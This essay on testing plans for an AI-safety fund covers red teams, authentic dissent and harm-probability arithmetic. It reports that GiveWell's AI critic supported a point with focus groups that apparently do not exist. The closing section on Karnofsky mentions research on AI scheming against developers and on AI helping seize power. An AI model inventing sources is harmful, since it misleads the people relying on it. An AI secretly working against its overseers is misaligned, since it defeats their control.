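GiveWell's red team had a big advantage because randomised trials had already shown that nets and preventive malaria medicine save lives. Before the exercise began, it was fairly clear that most of GiveWell's programmes did more good than harm, though GiveWell regards the case for vitamin A as much less certain. No one has run a randomised trial of AI safety laws, so the fund would have to try to identify harmful programmes with far weaker evidence. GiveWell's experience is good evidence that a red team can lead an organisation to move money between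 useful programmes, but much weaker evidence that a red team can recognise a harmful one.

### AI models as critics

Forty working weeks is a lot of effort for a small fund, and even GiveWell cannot spend that long on every grant. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes a faster version tried between May and September 2025. Staff first had ChatGPT 5 Pro write a 15-to-20-page summary of the academic literature on a programme, then gave it to an AI model along with GiveWell's own report and some internal documents. They asked the model to come up with 20 to 30 criticisms, check whether the report already covered each one, estimate how much each would matter, and keep the best 15. Preparation took about 15 minutes, and researchers then spent about an hour reviewing the output.

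| Programme | Critiques produced | Worth pursuing | New to GiveWell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Water chlorination | about 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Malnutrition treatment | about 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Syphilis screening and treatment | about 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Malaria vaccines | about 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Preventive malaria medicine | at least 15, from three versions of the exercise | 3 | 0 |
| Bed nets | about 15 | 3 | 1 |

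About 15% of the critiques were useful. Most of the rest reflected misunderstandings of GiveWell's methods, repeated points it had already dealt with, or would not have changed its conclusions. Still, across the six programmes, the work yielded six new leads and took about seven and a half hours of staff time. One lead was that malnourished children are weighed on admission, when they are at their worst, so some of them would have gained weight without treatment. GiveWell agreed that this probably inflates its estimates.

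Eleven of the 17 useful critiques raised problems that GiveWell had already spotted but left out of the documents it gave the model. Brendan Phillips, a GiveWell researcher, later said that these points were not in GiveWell's public writing on the topics either. The model therefore had not copied them from GiveWell, which is some evidence that it can find real faults.

One of the eleven was a possible backfire, in which free chlorine dispensers might make local officials less willing to invest in piped water. GiveWell thought this plausible and planned to look into it. But the model had supported the point by citing focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that do not seem to exist. It also estimated, without a sound basis, how much a problem would reduce cost-effectiveness. Staff concluded that AI was useful for brainstorming but could not be trusted to check facts.

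In December 2025, GiveWell's informal impression was that the useful share had risen to around 30%, mainly because newer models made fewer things up. It has since built a system in which several AI agents criticise from different "personas" and others control quality. Phillips said this system performs better than the original, but gave no figures. He expected a first pass by AI to be worthwhile in almost all cases by the end of 2026. More recently, in a blog summary of a podcast recorded in August 2026, GiveWell wrote that an AI model was catching errors in its cost-effectiveness calculations, with human oversight, but that it had had "more limited success" using AI to criticise its research.

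An outside developer claims much better results. *GiveWell’s AI red-teaming limitations aren’t a model problem* describes a system that splits the work between agents. Some investigate one narrow question each, another checks every citation, and another tests how each criticism changes GiveWell's spreadsheet. On water chlorination, 28 of 31 critiques (about 90%) passed the system's checks, for roughly $30 in computing costs. The 90% can't be compared with GiveWell's 15%, because GiveWell's researchers decided which critiques were useful to them, while the system graded its own output. The developer admits that its filters may be too lenient. A commenter pointed out that the developer had used a different AI model, so the design may not explain the improvement.

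Phillips found AI critics most useful on subjects with a large published literature that GiveWell has not studied closely, such as syphilis. They added little on bed nets, which GiveWell knows very well, or on malaria vaccines, which are too new to have much literature. State AI laws are also new, so his findings suggest that AI critics would give the fund modest help with its central question. They might help more with related subjects that have a longer record, such as how companies have responded to safety rules in other industries.

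### What intelligence agencies learned

Intelligence agencies have been trying to build criticism into their work for half a century. On 4 October 1973, American agencies judged that a major war between Israel and its Arab neighbours was unlikely. Egypt and Syria attacked two days later. William Colby, then director of central intelligence, wanted the agencies to challenge any consensus automatically.

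His staff spent most of 1974 on a proposal, and many of the senior officials they interviewed disliked the idea. Some thought that a person known to be playing devil's advocate would take increasingly extreme positions. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a rival assessment except worry about it. Others said that good analysts should question each other from the start, and that a special office would not make them do it. The staff also noticed that managers preferred the options least likely to have any effect.

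In February 1975, General Samuel Wilson suggested a compromise. A senior officer would argue the opposing case throughout the drafting of a report, but normally only when the subject was unusually important, the judgements were clearly controversial, or a mistake would have very serious consequences. There is no known record of Colby acting on this suggestion.

The following year, the agency had teams of outsiders assess the Soviet Union in competition with its own analysts. The teams on air defences and missile accuracy worked constructively and without publicity. A third team, given the much broader subject of Soviet objectives, wrote a long polemic against the agency's analysts, which somebody promptly leaked. Personalities may partly explain the difference, but scope probably mattered too. Evidence can settle a good deal about a missile's accuracy but less about a rival's ultimate aims,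 so critics are freer to argue their politics. A fund that asked its red team whether AI regulation is a good idea would risk the same problem.

The CIA set up a permanent unit only after another disaster. Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, its director, George Tenet, ordered the creation of a small "Red Cell", outside the main analytical offices, to think unconventionally. In 2004 Congress made alternative analysis a legal requirement. Agencies later trained their analysts in "structured analytic techniques", which are step-by-step methods such as brainstorming, checking key assumptions, devil's advocacy and red-teaming.

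In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 review for the American research organisation RAND, Artner, Girven and Bruce reported that U.S. intelligence agencies did not systematically evaluate whether these techniques worked. The reviewers read three sets of intelligence reports and found signs of the techniques in 6 of 29, 4 of 14 and 8 of 20. The reports that used them generally considered a wider range of outcomes.

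This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The most common technique in these reports was writing alternative scenarios, and a report with several scenarios will cover more outcomes than one with a single forecast. Artner and colleagues did not check which reports turned out to be right. The older experiments they cite had mixed results. For example, structured hypothesis testing made military analysts markedly more accurate in one of two tests but had little effect in the other.

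Reviewers disagree most about the technique of analysis of competing hypotheses. Analysts list every explanation they can think of, compare each piece of evidence with all of them, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. The dissertation *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* surveyed a large body of research and found moderate to strong evidence for this technique, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. Later reviewers also found support for brainstorming and devil's advocacy, but none for analysis of competing hypotheses. Taken together, six experiments suggest that it improves people's judgements little or not at all, and may make them worse.

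The dissertation itself hints at why. It concluded that weighing evidence by its importance matters more than looking for evidence against each explanation, the technique's most distinctive step. It also found that working face to face makes people less creative. An experiment supported both points, but with only 21 graduate students. If they hold for red teams, the critics should write down faults separately before they meet and spend more time ranking those faults than adding to them.

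Some experiments cited by Artner and colleagues also found that devil's advocacy left people more confident in the view they already held, so support for it is less solid than agreement between reviewers might suggest. In the dissertation's survey of 80 analysts at one agency, a third said they never used this family of techniques. Time pressure made no significant difference to use, but training did, and so did analysts' opinion of the techniques. More recently, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) proposed combining the techniques more closely with forecasting in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, which would at least give agencies predictions they could later mark right or wrong.

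### Outside criticism of AI safety plans

AI safety has many critics, but most of them don't have access to the private reasoning behind the work they criticize, and nobody is obliged to answer them. In 2022, members of the effective altruism movement, which funds a good deal of AI safety work, held a contest with cash prizes for criticism of the movement's ideas and projects. Jennifer Lin won one of the top prizes for a review of "biological anchors", an influential method of forecasting when AI will become powerful enough to transform the world.

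The contest gave people a reason to criticise funders they might otherwise have wanted to please. However, it rewarded well-argued critiques whether or not anyone acted on them. No AI safety funder seems to have published an account like GiveWell's, listing the grants it changed in response to the entries. Some entries may still have changed minds without anyone recording it.

Public criticism sometimes gets an answer. In August 2022, OpenAI set out a plan to have AI systems do much of the research needed to keep later, more capable systems safe. Critics objected that a system able to do this research might already be dangerous. Jan Leike, who led the work, published a reply to common objections that December. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a large team to pursue the same basic idea.

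The objection therefore did not change the main decision. That may have been the right outcome, since a red team can do its job well and still leave a sound plan unchanged. But outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had weighed the objection and found it unconvincing or had never seriously considered stopping. A written record of what the company would have done if the critics had been right would have helped them tell.

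### Red-teaming the fund's campaign

Suppose the fund hires five people for two weeks, at a cost of about $40,000, or 2% of the grant. One has drafted state technology laws, one has tested models for a developer, and one has lobbied against AI bills. The other two evaluate grants in unrelated fields. They all report to the fund's director, not to the programme officer who proposed the campaign. The director has asked them only whether paying for the campaign would leave the risk from AI higher than doing nothing would, and what would have to change to prevent that.

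The critics get the draft bill, the budget, the officer's estimates and the agreement with the campaign's organisers. They need this access to find specific faults. A pre-mortem might produce the general worry that companies will relax once their models have passed a test, while a critic who reads the bill line by line might discover that clause 14 gives them a reason to, by protecting a developer from lawsuits if its model passes.

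For each fault, the critics ask what the fund would do if they were right. If it would carry on exactly as before, the fault goes to the bottom of the list, however embarrassing it is. Their four most important findings might look like this:

| Fault | What it affects | The officer's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clause 14 protects developers from lawsuits if their models pass | Sign | Accepts; the campaign will support the bill only without this clause |
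| The agreement lets the organisers accept a bill that moves the testing duty to companies that build applications | Sign | Accepts; the fund will rewrite the agreement before paying |
| The largest developers already run most of the tests in the bill | Size | Disputes; the bill would also stop them from dropping those tests later |
| The officer gives the bill an 80% chance of passing, far above the base rate for state AI bills | Size | Accepts in part; lowers the estimate to 40% and asks whether the grant is still worthwhile |

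The faults that could make the campaign harmful come first, since a more effective campaign would only make clause 14 more likely to become law. Faults that merely reduce the campaign's benefit still matter, since together they might show that the $2 million would do more good elsewhere.

The officer's reply to the third fault may well be right, but the director has to judge it because the director has less invested in the campaign. The director should also ask the critics where the officer has been too pessimistic. GiveWell warned that its own findings might lean negative, as one would expect when people are told to find problems.

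Before the fund decides, the critics write down what they expect to see if their main worries are justified, for example that sponsors will offer to trade clause 14 for votes, or that developers will cut back on tests the bill does not mention. A year later, someone who took no part in the exercise compares these predictions with what happened. The comparison can show which critics were worth listening to, though not whether the risk from AI went up or down. The same person should also note any serious problem that nobody on the red team raised, as GiveWell did with the vitamin A evidence.

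## Dissent: finding people who disagree before acting

Members of a strategy red team look for faults because someone asked them to, and some may privately like the plan. Authentic dissent comes from a person who believes the plan is a mistake. Psychologists who study groups have evidence that a dissenter can improve how everyone else thinks, even when the dissenter is wrong.

### How one dissenter can change a decision

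People who agree tend to look for information that supports what they already want to do. If everyone at the invented fund likes the campaign, they will read polls showing that voters want AI regulation and never get round to reading about safety laws that went wrong. A colleague who dislikes the campaign has probably read about those laws already.

A dissenter can also break a false consensus, in which several people have doubts and each assumes that nobody else does. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, has studied dissent for decades. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she says that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, so a single challenger frees other people to speak, even if that challenger is mistaken.

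Sometimes the problem is that different people hold different facts. Suppose three members of the fund's staff each know something about the bill:

- The programme officer knows that the sponsors plan to add a line barring state agencies from setting stricter tests.
- The lawyer knows that a state agency is already drafting stricter tests under its existing powers.
- The press officer knows that the largest developers have stopped opposing the bill.

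Taken separately, the extra line looks like tidy drafting, the agency's work looks encouraging, and the developers' silence looks like progress. Together, these three facts suggest that the bill would replace a strict rule with a weak one and that the developers have noticed. Psychologists call this situation, in which a group has all the information it needs but each member's share points to the wrong choice, a hidden profile. Someone who thinks the bill is a mistake has a reason to ask questions that would bring out all three facts.

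### Real dissenters and devil's advocates

If nobody disagrees, a manager can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the plan. Nemeth doubted that this would work as well as real disagreement, and she and her colleagues published two experiments on the question in 2001. She describes both in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

In one experiment, groups of four people, separated by partitions, discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive for pain and suffering. The options ran from $1 to more than $525,000, and every participant favoured less than $150,000. The researchers had scripted all the messages each participant received. Some participants learned that everyone agreed with them. Others saw one person argue for a high award, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The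 dissenter's arguments were the same in both cases.

Participants then wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate came up with more reasons for the view they already held.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports the other experiment, which tested whether a better devil's advocate could be as effective as a sincere dissenter. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds while the researchers' accomplice typed scripted objections. In some groups the accomplice was a sincere dissenter. In others the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate, and the group knew that she agreed with the objections, knew that she disagreed, or knew nothing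 about her views. Afterwards, participants listed as many solutions as they could. Only those who had faced the sincere dissenter listed more, and their solutions were also more creative. The devil's advocate did not produce this benefit even when the group knew she agreed with the objections.

Nemeth argues that people treat a role-player differently because they can't change the mind of someone who is acting. A sincere opponent who keeps arguing, even though it hurts their standing in the group, makes people consider that they may be wrong.

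Because the scripts were identical, better arguments cannot explain the results. The experiments show that people thought more widely, but not that they decided better, because Nemeth and her colleagues counted thoughts and solutions, and neither problem had a right answer. In *Better Than Individuals?*, a review of the wider research, O'Connor and Nemeth (2019) conclude that dissent improves decisions on balance and that it should be authentic, though Nemeth is not a neutral judge of her own theory.

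In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found a similar pattern among people who were not following a script. They put 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies into groups of three. In some groups all three members had privately chosen the same option beforehand, and in others one member had chosen differently. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to prevent a bias towards seeking information that supported the group's favourite option.

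Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) made the same comparison for escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because one has already invested in it. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, they asked people how they would divide money between two alternatives, formed groups of three who agreed or disagreed, and gave some groups a devil's advocate. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, found that people reinvest in a failing option because they still prefer it, whether or not they were responsible for choosing it. This is a good reason to expect sincerity to matter, since a devil's advocate who privately prefers the failing option is as inclined to reinvest as everyone else.

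### Why assigned advocates sometimes help

Other researchers have had better results with devil's advocates. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon found that an assigned advocate helped groups pool hidden information. Charles Schwenk reviewed the research in 1990 and, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), found that people who faced an advocate made better judgements than those who did not.

These findings conflict with Nemeth's less than they seem to, because Schwenk compared having an advocate with having none, while Nemeth mainly compared an advocate with a sincere dissenter. An advocate could easily be better than no advocate but worse than a sincere dissenter.

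The two kinds of critic may also be good for different things. Somebody has to ask what might be wrong with the bill to bring out a fact that only the lawyer knows, but it hardly matters whether they mean the criticism. Getting colleagues to reconsider a plan they like is harder, because they have to take the objection seriously. This would explain why advocates helped groups share facts but did not widen people's thinking in Nemeth's experiments. However, this explanation is an inference from separate studies, and a proper test would try both kinds of critic on both tasks.

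Nemeth's scripts probably also made the devil's advocates seem more effective than they would be in a real meeting, where an advocate has to make up the arguments. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research showing that people struggle to argue for things they don't believe. Their objections come out superficial or unpersuasive. The gap between a real dissenter and an appointed one may therefore be wider in an office than in her laboratory.

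The form of the criticism also makes some difference. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Some used a devil's advocate, and others used dialectical inquiry, in which critics also propose a rival plan. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer. A fund that cannot find a dissenter should probably still appoint an advocate, mainly to ask for facts and test assumptions.

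Disagreement also has drawbacks. De Dreu and Weingart combined studies of conflict in working teams and found that teams which disagreed more about their work tended to perform worse. A larger review in 2012 found that the link was close to zero. Neither result shows that dissent does damage, since teams that are already failing may argue more, but both are reasons not to assume that more argument is always better. The findings may also not apply to an afternoon with an outside critic, which is very different from months of conflict between colleagues.

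### When the facts come out and nobody changes their mind

Hidden-profile experiments allow a stricter test of dissent because one option is correct. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, had 281 groups of five choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. The researchers divided 30 facts about the cities among the members so that every member started with the same wrong favourite. The cities' scores below count each good fact as plus one and each bad fact as minus one.

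| | Eldoron | Myloria | Cragnio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All the facts together | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| The facts any one member saw | 1 or 2 | 3 | 1 or 2 |

Some groups had an AI facilitator that knew nothing about the cities but kept track of pros and cons and called on people who had gone quiet. These groups mentioned about three more facts than groups without help, and every member contributed something new in 61% of them, compared with 39% of unaided groups. Yet 23% of them chose Eldoron, compared with 31% of unaided groups, a difference that could be due to chance. Groups with human facilitators did no better.

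The groups often had enough information to choose correctly. If the groups with an AI facilitator had added up the facts they mentioned, 63% would have picked Eldoron. But their choices depended much more on what they heard about Myloria, the city they all liked at the start, than on what they heard about Eldoron. So for the fund, getting the lawyer, the programme officer and the press officer to share what they know may not be enough if all three already want the campaign to go ahead.

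Initial disagreement seems to help with this. In a 2006 experiment, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hidden profile with four job candidates (*Group decision making in hidden profile situations*). Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that began in disagreement found the best candidate more often, even when no member had preferred that person at the start. This is the best evidence that dissent improves decisions as well as discussion, although an earlier hidden-profile experiment, by Stasser and Titus in 1985, found no benefit.

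In all these puzzles, the group already has the information it needs to find the answer. But whether a safety law will backfire may depend on facts that neither the fund's staff nor their critics know, such as how a developer will respond two years later, and dissent can't bring out those facts.

### Asking an AI model to disagree

An AI model might seem an ideal devil's advocate because it has no career to protect and can keep arguing indefinitely. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim et al., 2025) tested one on 48 people in 12 groups. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", whose bonus supposedly depended on the seniors' opinion of them. The researchers gave the seniors reasons to prefer a safe choice and the junior reasons to prefer a bold one. Each group then discussed one decision by themselves and another with an AI model that challenged the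 majority view after about every eight messages.

People were more satisfied when the AI took part. On a seven-point scale, their rating of the decision rose from 5.31 to 5.89, and their rating of the discussion rose from 5.10 to 5.55. Psychological safety, the feeling that one can speak up without being punished, did not rise significantly. The tasks were to promote an employee and choose a contractor, and neither had a right answer. The experiment measured whether participants thought they had decided well, which is a poor guide to whether they had. After a lively debate, a group may feel especially satisfied with a harmful plan.

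The team's follow-up paper, *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), covers 96 people in 24 groups, probably including the original 12, because some of the scores are identical. It added a version in which the junior could privately send objections to the AI, which reworded them and posted them as its own. The researchers expected this to protect juniors, but the juniors felt less safe, averaging 3.17 out of 7 compared with 4.25 without the AI. They also felt they had less influence. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

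Only 12 juniors used the private channel, but the result fits Nemeth's account. Rewording the objection hid that someone in the group believed it, so the seniors lost their main reason to take it seriously, and the junior had to watch them dismiss it. Across all conditions, about 80% of final decisions matched what the seniors wanted.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment, did measure whether groups chose correctly. Each of 138 groups of three had to choose the best of three job candidates. In two-thirds of the groups, an AI model summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when people seemed to be agreeing too soon. It did not know how the candidates compared. With the AI, 56.5% of groups unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 32.6% without it. The rate was the same whether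 the AI wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

Nobody can tell how much of this impressive gain came from the devil's advocacy, because the AI did three things at once. The definition of success may also explain part of the gain. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and the AI made groups much more likely to vote unanimously. In some groups, the AI may only have persuaded the third member to accept an answer the other two had already found.

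Groups began differently in the city experiment. Córdova and colleagues gave each member information that favoured a different candidate, so their groups began in disagreement, while all of Alsobay's participants began with the same wrong favourite. An AI model may therefore be able to help a group use existing disagreement, but not make up for a lack of it. But Córdova and colleagues also used a newer model, smaller groups and a simpler rule for which choice was correct. Groups without help did about equally well in the two experiments, which suggests that disagreement alone did not make the later task easy.

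### Finding dissenters and recording what they say

The fund should first look for dissenters who argued against similar campaigns before it asked them to, because someone who becomes sceptical on request is close to being a devil's advocate. The Catholic Church created the post of devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against proposed saints, and abolished the traditional role in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited a sincere critic, the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had already called her a fraud. The Church heard his argument but decided it was irrelevant.

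At least one dissenter should share the fund's aim. A person who thinks AI poses no serious danger will say that the campaign is pointless, which is an argument about whether to work on the problem at all. Someone who is just as worried as the fund can argue that the campaign would make things worse. Suppose the fund picks a former state official who publicly opposed a similar bill because it would block stricter rules, and an organiser who refused to join the campaign because they feared it would split the parties. It also invites a developer's lobbyist, who sincerely opposes the campaign but is well paid to do so. The fund should check the lobbyist's facts with particular care.

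If nobody who disagrees is available, Nemeth suggests in her Behavioral Scientist interview that somebody write out the opposing case over several days as a near substitute. This gives the writer time to find arguments they take seriously.

Next, the director collects everyone's views in writing before any discussion. Staff and dissenters list the relevant facts and, on a separate page, say whether they would fund the campaign. The director circulates only the facts at first, because Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found in 2010 that groups make worse decisions when members know each other's preferences. Junior staff will also find it easier to disagree if they have already put their views in writing. The director should keep dissenters' names on their objections unless they fear retaliation, given what happened when an AI model passed on juniors' views as its own.

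In the invented case, the lists include the agency's stricter tests, the line that would block them and the developers' silence. The former official sees the connection because she has warned about it before, and asks what the agency will do if the bill fails. The lawyer replies that the agency expects to finish its rules within a year. For the first time, the staff compare the bill with what would happen without it.

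The director then asks what would change each person's mind. The former official says she would support the bill if it let agencies set stricter tests. The organiser would support it if it had sponsors from both parties before any advertising began. The lobbyist can't think of anything. He may still be right, but the fund has nothing to check. The director asks the programme officer the same question, and he says he would drop the campaign if the sponsors insisted on blocking the agency. He and the former official disagree mainly about whether the sponsors will give way, which the fund can find out by asking the sponsors.

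Finally, the director records an answer to every objection. She accepts the former official's objection and makes the change to the bill a condition of the grant. She rejects the organiser's because waiting for a second party would mean losing a legislative session, but she writes that a party-line vote in committee would be evidence that the organiser was right. The dissenters have no veto, since almost any plan has a sincere opponent and a fund that needed everyone's agreement would rarely make a grant. The written answers give them reasons they can dispute and, later, a way to see who judged the matter better.

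### ControlAI and the advisers who disagreed

A dispute from early 2026 shows what happens without such a record. The campaign group ControlAI briefs British lawmakers on the risk that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could cause human extinction. Gabriel Alfour, who originated this strategy, wrote in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026) that many experts had advised against it. They told him the subject was too far outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that politicians can discuss without seeming extreme. Some also mentioned "downside risks" and recommended focusing on current issues instead.

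Alfour concludes that they were wrong. In just over a year, ControlAI briefed more than 150 lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. He adds that the campaign led to two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026.

The 112 signatures are good evidence against the claim that politicians could not bear to hear about extinction. They are much weaker evidence about risks such as provoking opponents or causing a split between the parties, because those harms could take more than a year to appear and would not reduce the number of signatures.

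Readers who replied to *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community* questioned even the count of supporters. One found that only about 35 of the 112 sat in the 650-member House of Commons, while the rest came from the House of Lords and the Welsh, Scottish and Northern Irish assemblies. For comparison, 33 MPs signed a parliamentary motion that February on the dangers of AI chatbots. The same reader looked up five of the MPs and found only one who had spoken publicly about superintelligence. Another argued that lawmakers can easily sign a vague statement but must be truly persuaded to pass a law that costs companies a lot of money. A third asked how many MPs ControlAI had approached, since 35 supporters out of 50 would mean more than 35 out of 600.

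Other readers were impressed, including one who had thought the strategy was a long shot and now felt much more hopeful. Alfour replied to his main critic that the essay was meant to show that experts had wrongly declared the subject politically impossible, not to report on ControlAI's impact. The critic answered that he didn't know who these experts were or exactly what they had said.

Readers cannot settle that point from the exchange. The advisers were largely wrong if they predicted that lawmakers would refuse to listen, but it is too early to judge a prediction that the campaign would do more harm than good over five years. Alfour had real dissenters, but the essay does not name them or give their predictions in a checkable form.

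The essay also treats objections partly as evidence of the objectors' motives. Alfour asks readers whose first thought is that signing a statement isn't regulation to consider why they thought of it. He may be right that some advisers were protecting their reputations or their friendships with people at AI companies. If so, several of them may have been repeating one shared worry, which a fund should not count as several independent warnings. But someone with a bad motive can still make a correct prediction, so the fund would have to judge the prediction separately from the motive.

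Even a perfect forecast would not settle all of the disagreement. Alfour thinks that people who believe AI could cause extinction and work on policy have a duty to say so, whatever the political effect. Someone who holds that view has a reason to go ahead with the campaign even if it might backfire. ControlAI could still have asked each adviser to predict in writing how many lawmakers would sign within a year, what damage to expect and when it would show. If it had, the predictions about signatures could already be checked against the actual number.

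## Putting a number on the chance that an action does harm

ControlAI's advisers warned of "downside risks", a phrase that could mean a 1% chance of minor trouble or a 40% chance of disaster. Asking for a number forces the person giving the warning to say which they mean. The plan's chance of success can fail to reflect the harm at all, even though it is the obvious number to ask for.

The invented fund's programme officer now gives the bill a 40% chance of passing. The campaign could do harm whether the bill passes or fails. Someone who reads the 40% as the campaign's chance of success will overlook that harm and treat the other 60% as only wasted money.

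### Three outcomes instead of two

The staff can fix this by allowing for three outcomes. The campaign lowers the risk from AI, makes no real difference or raises the risk:

expected value = P(help) × gain − P(harm) × loss

P(help) is the probability that the campaign lowers the risk, and P(harm) is the probability that it raises it. The gain is the average fall in risk if the campaign helps, and the loss is the average rise if it does harm. The remaining probability is that the campaign has no effect, which adds nothing to the sum. The expected value is the average result the fund would get if it could take the same gamble many times.

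The staff use the size of the gain as their unit, so the gain is 1. They think harm would be half as large again, because a bad law or a split between the parties would be hard to undo, so the loss is 1.5. Then they divide up the probabilities:

| | Helps | No effect | Does harm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The bill passes | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| The bill fails | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
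| Total | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 1.00 |

The expected value is 0.30 × 1 − 0.15 × 1.5, or 0.075. If the officer had counted only the chance of helping, he would have got 0.30, four times as much. Most of the harm in this example comes from futures in which the bill fails.

A positive expected value is not enough to justify the grant. If a research project at the same price had an expected value of 0.1, the fund should prefer the research project.

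### How little it takes to reverse the verdict

The campaign breaks even when the expected harm equals the expected benefit:

break-even P(harm) = P(help) × gain ÷ loss = 0.30 × 1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.20

The staff's estimate of 0.15 is only five percentage points below the break-even chance of harm, 0.20. That calculation holds P(help) at 0.30, so any increase in the chance of harm lowers the chance of no effect. If it lowers the chance of helping instead, the campaign breaks even when the chance of harm reaches 0.18 and P(help) has fallen to 0.27.

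| Change to the estimates | Expected value |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.075 |
| P(harm) rises from 0.15 to 0.21 | −0.015 |
| P(help) falls from 0.30 to 0.22 | −0.005 |
| Loss rises from 1.5 to 2.1 | −0.015 |
| P(help) 0.27, P(harm) 0.17 and loss 1.6 | −0.002 |

The last row should worry the fund most. It needs three errors, but each is so small that nobody could hope to detect it.

Knowing the break-even point makes the argument easier to settle. Colleagues who disagree about whether the chance of harm is 8% or 14% can stop arguing, since the campaign is worth running at either figure. If one of them thinks it is 25%, they need to resolve the disagreement, because that is above the break-even point.

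The same arithmetic can be used to evaluate a compromise. One of the fund's dissenters wanted sponsors from both parties before any advertising began, and the director refused because waiting would mean losing a legislative session. Suppose waiting would cut P(harm) from 0.15 to 0.10. The expected value would then be P(help) minus 0.15, which exceeds 0.075 as long as P(help) stays above 0.225. So the director was right to refuse only if the delay would eliminate more than a quarter of the campaign's chance of helping, which she may believe but had not previously had to state.

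### Ranges, separate estimates and overlapping routes

Single figures suggest more knowledge than the staff have. If pressed, they might say that P(harm) could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.30 and the loss anywhere from 0.5 to 3. With P(help) still at 0.30, the expected value varies widely:

| | Loss 0.5 | Loss 1.5 | Loss 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P(harm) 0.05 | 0.275 | 0.225 | 0.15 |
| P(harm) 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.075 | −0.15 |
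| P(harm) 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.60 |

Six of the nine results are positive. But if all nine are equally likely, their average is only about 0.02, because each range extends further above its middle estimate than below it. The campaign looked better when the staff used only their middle estimates.

The average also assumes that the chance of harm and its size are unrelated. They may well rise together, since bitter politics in a state make a party split both more likely and harder to repair. If only the three results on the diagonal from top left to bottom right are possible, the average is about −0.08 and the fund should not pay for the campaign.

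The fund should also collect several people's estimates in writing, as it did with their views on the campaign. Suppose five people put P(harm) at 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.30. The average is 0.15, which tends to be more reliable than one person's guess if the five people's errors are unrelated. The director should still ask the person who said 0.30 for their reasons before relying on the average, because they may know something the others don't.

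Breaking harm down into separate routes makes each one easier to think about, but it can lead to double counting. The staff might see a 20% chance that the campaign splits the parties and a 15% chance that companies drop safety checks of their own. Adding these gives 35%, which is too high because both could happen in the same future, and because the law would still do more good than harm in some futures where one or both happen. A party split that only reduces the law's benefit should lower the estimated gain without adding to P(harm).

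To avoid this, the staff can first sort each imagined future by its total effect, and then assign the harmful ones to their main cause. They might divide the 0.15 like this:

- 0.04 for a law that weakens developers' own precautions
- 0.02 for a law that splits the parties
- 0.06 for a failed campaign that provokes opponents
- 0.03 for a failed campaign that convinces legislators AI safety is a losing issue

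A future with two kinds of damage counts once, with a larger loss.

### Karnofsky's odds

Holden Karnofsky put the odds that a well-defined safety project is beneficial close to even in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in 2025. Rob Wiblin asked him whether people could be reasonably confident, with odds of perhaps 60 to 40, or whether the odds were more like 51 to 49. Karnofsky said he tended to think "it's worse than 51/49". He expects the odds to get closer to even as people discover more considerations they had missed.

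Karnofsky gave the example of research on detecting and preventing scheming (an AI system secretly working against its developers). This research could do harm by drawing people away from another approach that would have worked, or by convincing them that they had solved the problem. Wiblin added that it could help a group use AI to seize power. Karnofsky also mentioned a more ordinary way to do harm, in which someone doing good safety work annoys the wrong person.

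These odds concern the effect on humanity's future over billions of years. Karnofsky agreed that 60 to 40 was more reasonable for narrower aims, and said that even malaria nets would be close to 50/50 if judged by their effects on all future generations.

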